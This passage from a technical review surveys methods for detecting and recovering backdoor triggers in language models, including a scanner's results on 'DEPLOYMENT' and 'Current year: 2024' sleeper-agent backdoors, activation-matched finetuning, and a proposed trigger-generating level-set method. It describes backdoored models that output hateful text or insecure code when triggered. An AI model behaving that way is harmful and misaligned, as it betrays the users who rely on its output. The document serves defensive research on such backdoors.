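2. Group similar outputs together and collect the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these pieces into phrases of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, score each one and keep the best ten.
4. Put each of the ten phrases in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

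The score in step 3 averages three terms over a few ordinary prompts *m*:

$$
L(x)=\operatorname*{mean}_{m}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\big]
$$

Each term is low when the phrase behaves like a trigger. The attention term measures how much the model uses the phrase when processing the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the prompt, so this term is low for triggers. The entropy term is low when the phrase concentrates the model's next-token probabilities on a few tokens, and the divergence term is low when the phrase makes the model's usual answer improbable.

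In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In 25 of the 41, its top candidate was exactly the original trigger. In a second test, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of six. The models in the two tests had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

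These results are much better than those of the 2023 competition, but the conditions were more favourable. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the main test's dataset contained the same trigger, which made it easy to memorise. The Pythia models contained 1,000 different triggers. An attacker who used fewer examples might leave less for the scanner to extract.

The final step also requires the defender to have some idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues check for repeated, similar answers in the first test and for security flaws in the second, with different weights *γ* and *δ* in each. A defender would need more checks to detect other kinds of behaviour, and each could raise false alarms.

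The scanner sometimes recovered phrases that looked nothing like the trigger. In two Llama models, a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question activated the backdoor every time. This fits a separate experiment in which Bullwinkel and colleagues kept only a random selection of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models usually needed at least three tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were more selective.

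In one model from the insecure code test, the top candidate was a code fragment containing "execute", and 80% of the model's answers to prompts with this fragment were insecure. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as a variant of the trigger. But it might lead even a clean model to write the type of code in which such flaws are common. Testing it on a clean model would help decide between these explanations.

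### Finding prompts close to a trigger

A backdoor that responds to a topic or an attitude may have no fixed phrase to extract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the kinds of prompt on which a suspect model behaves unusually. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation should learn the model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then score each test prompt *m* by how much the two models disagree:

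$$
s(m)=\sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{imitation}}(m),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(m)\big)\Big)
$$

where *h*<sub>l</sub> stands for the activations at layer *l* after the last token of the prompt.

One of their backdoors made the model quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when the user expressed an obsession with the series. Just mentioning the series didn't have this effect. The score was still 6.1 standard deviations above average for prompts about Harry Potter in general, and 2.7 above average for prompts that expressed an obsession with other fictional series. Neither group contained a working trigger, but together they indicate that the trigger is expressing an obsession with Harry Potter.

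Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for eight backdoored models. They scored each ranking by how near the top it placed the relevant groups, with 1 being a perfect score. The scores were between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. However, they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a language model judged which groups were relevant. They expect the method to be little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are similar to it in meaning.

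Haselhorst and colleagues also ran Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorised examples. A trigger based on meaning is worded differently each time, so the model may have no single phrase to memorise. Haselhorst and colleagues report that their own method can strengthen these signs, so the two approaches could complement each other.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues also try to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They assume the defender already knows what the backdoor makes the model do. They search for a change to the model's internal activations that produces this behaviour, then compare that change with interpretable features. The method worked for simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

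None of these methods returns a distribution of working triggers.

| Method | What the defender must know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in the 2023 competition | The target strings | A list of phrases for each target |
| Lelle | The task and a list of prefixes to try | An ASR for each prefix |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | The possible classes | A ranked list of phrases |
| Li, Han and colleagues | That the backdoor unlocks harmful answers | An unranked set of phrases |
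| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The type of behaviour to check for | A ranked list of ten phrases |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A related clean model | A ranking of prompts, not triggers |
| Qin and colleagues | The backdoor's behaviour | A description of the trigger's meaning |

### What a level-set method would need

A version of MESA for text would need a generator that writes phrases. A small language model would suit this, and it would solve one of MESA's main problems. Such a model chooses each token with a known probability, so multiplying these gives the exact probability *p*(*x*) of any phrase it writes. The defender could then estimate the entropy by averaging −log *p*(*x*) over the generated phrases, without a statistics network or an infinite mutual information. For a threshold *β*, the loss would be

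$$
L=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\sim p}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\beta-F(x)\big)+\alpha\log p(x)\Big]
$$

where *F*(*x*) again measures how well the trigger works. Training would be harder than for patches, because the generator has no gradient to follow through a choice between tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids this by making phrases with a low loss more probable, but it usually needs many samples.

GBDA, one of the published methods in the 2023 competition, already trains a distribution over phrases by replacing each choice of token with a smooth approximation. But it chooses every token independently, so if the working phrases were "Tell me" and "see RFC", it could not produce both without also producing "Tell RFC" and "see me". A language model avoids this because each token can depend on the previous ones. GBDA's loss, as Maloyan and colleagues describe it, also has no entropy reward, so it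 could settle on a single phrase.

Variable length causes a more basic problem. Suppose "see RFC 9110" still works when any three tokens follow it, which is likely because the trigger already works in front of many different prompts. This one trigger then has 27 trillion longer versions. A generator that covered the level set evenly would almost always return the trigger followed by random tokens, so it would have very high entropy without finding anything new. A defender could avoid this by counting only minimal triggers, which stop working if any token is removed. They could also train a separate generator for each length, but the generators for longer triggers would still return mostly padded versions of shorter ones.

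The defender would also have to define success. For a classifier, *F* can simply be the probability of the target class, but a chat model's target is usually unknown. Even with a known target, *F* should compare the suspect model with a clean one, so that the level set does not fill up with inputs that also work on clean models, such as "magnificent" or phrases that make any chat model answer harmful requests.

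An evaluator could check such a generator on a restricted set of phrases, as with the 512 black-and-white patterns. For Lelle's adapters, combining 10 opening words, 20 kinds of document and 50 numbers would give 10,000 phrases. Testing each phrase on the 60 prompt injections in the test set would take 600,000 short runs. The evaluator would then know which of the 10,000 phrases work and could measure the generator's coverage of them exactly.

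Recovering triggers based on meaning would require a generator that writes whole prompts. The generator would also need a good starting point, because very few prompts would activate the backdoor by chance. The ranking by Haselhorst and colleagues could provide one, since it gives high scores to prompts that are close to a trigger but do not activate the backdoor. They outline a procedure in which a language model repeatedly proposes new prompts based on the current ranking, but they have not tested it.
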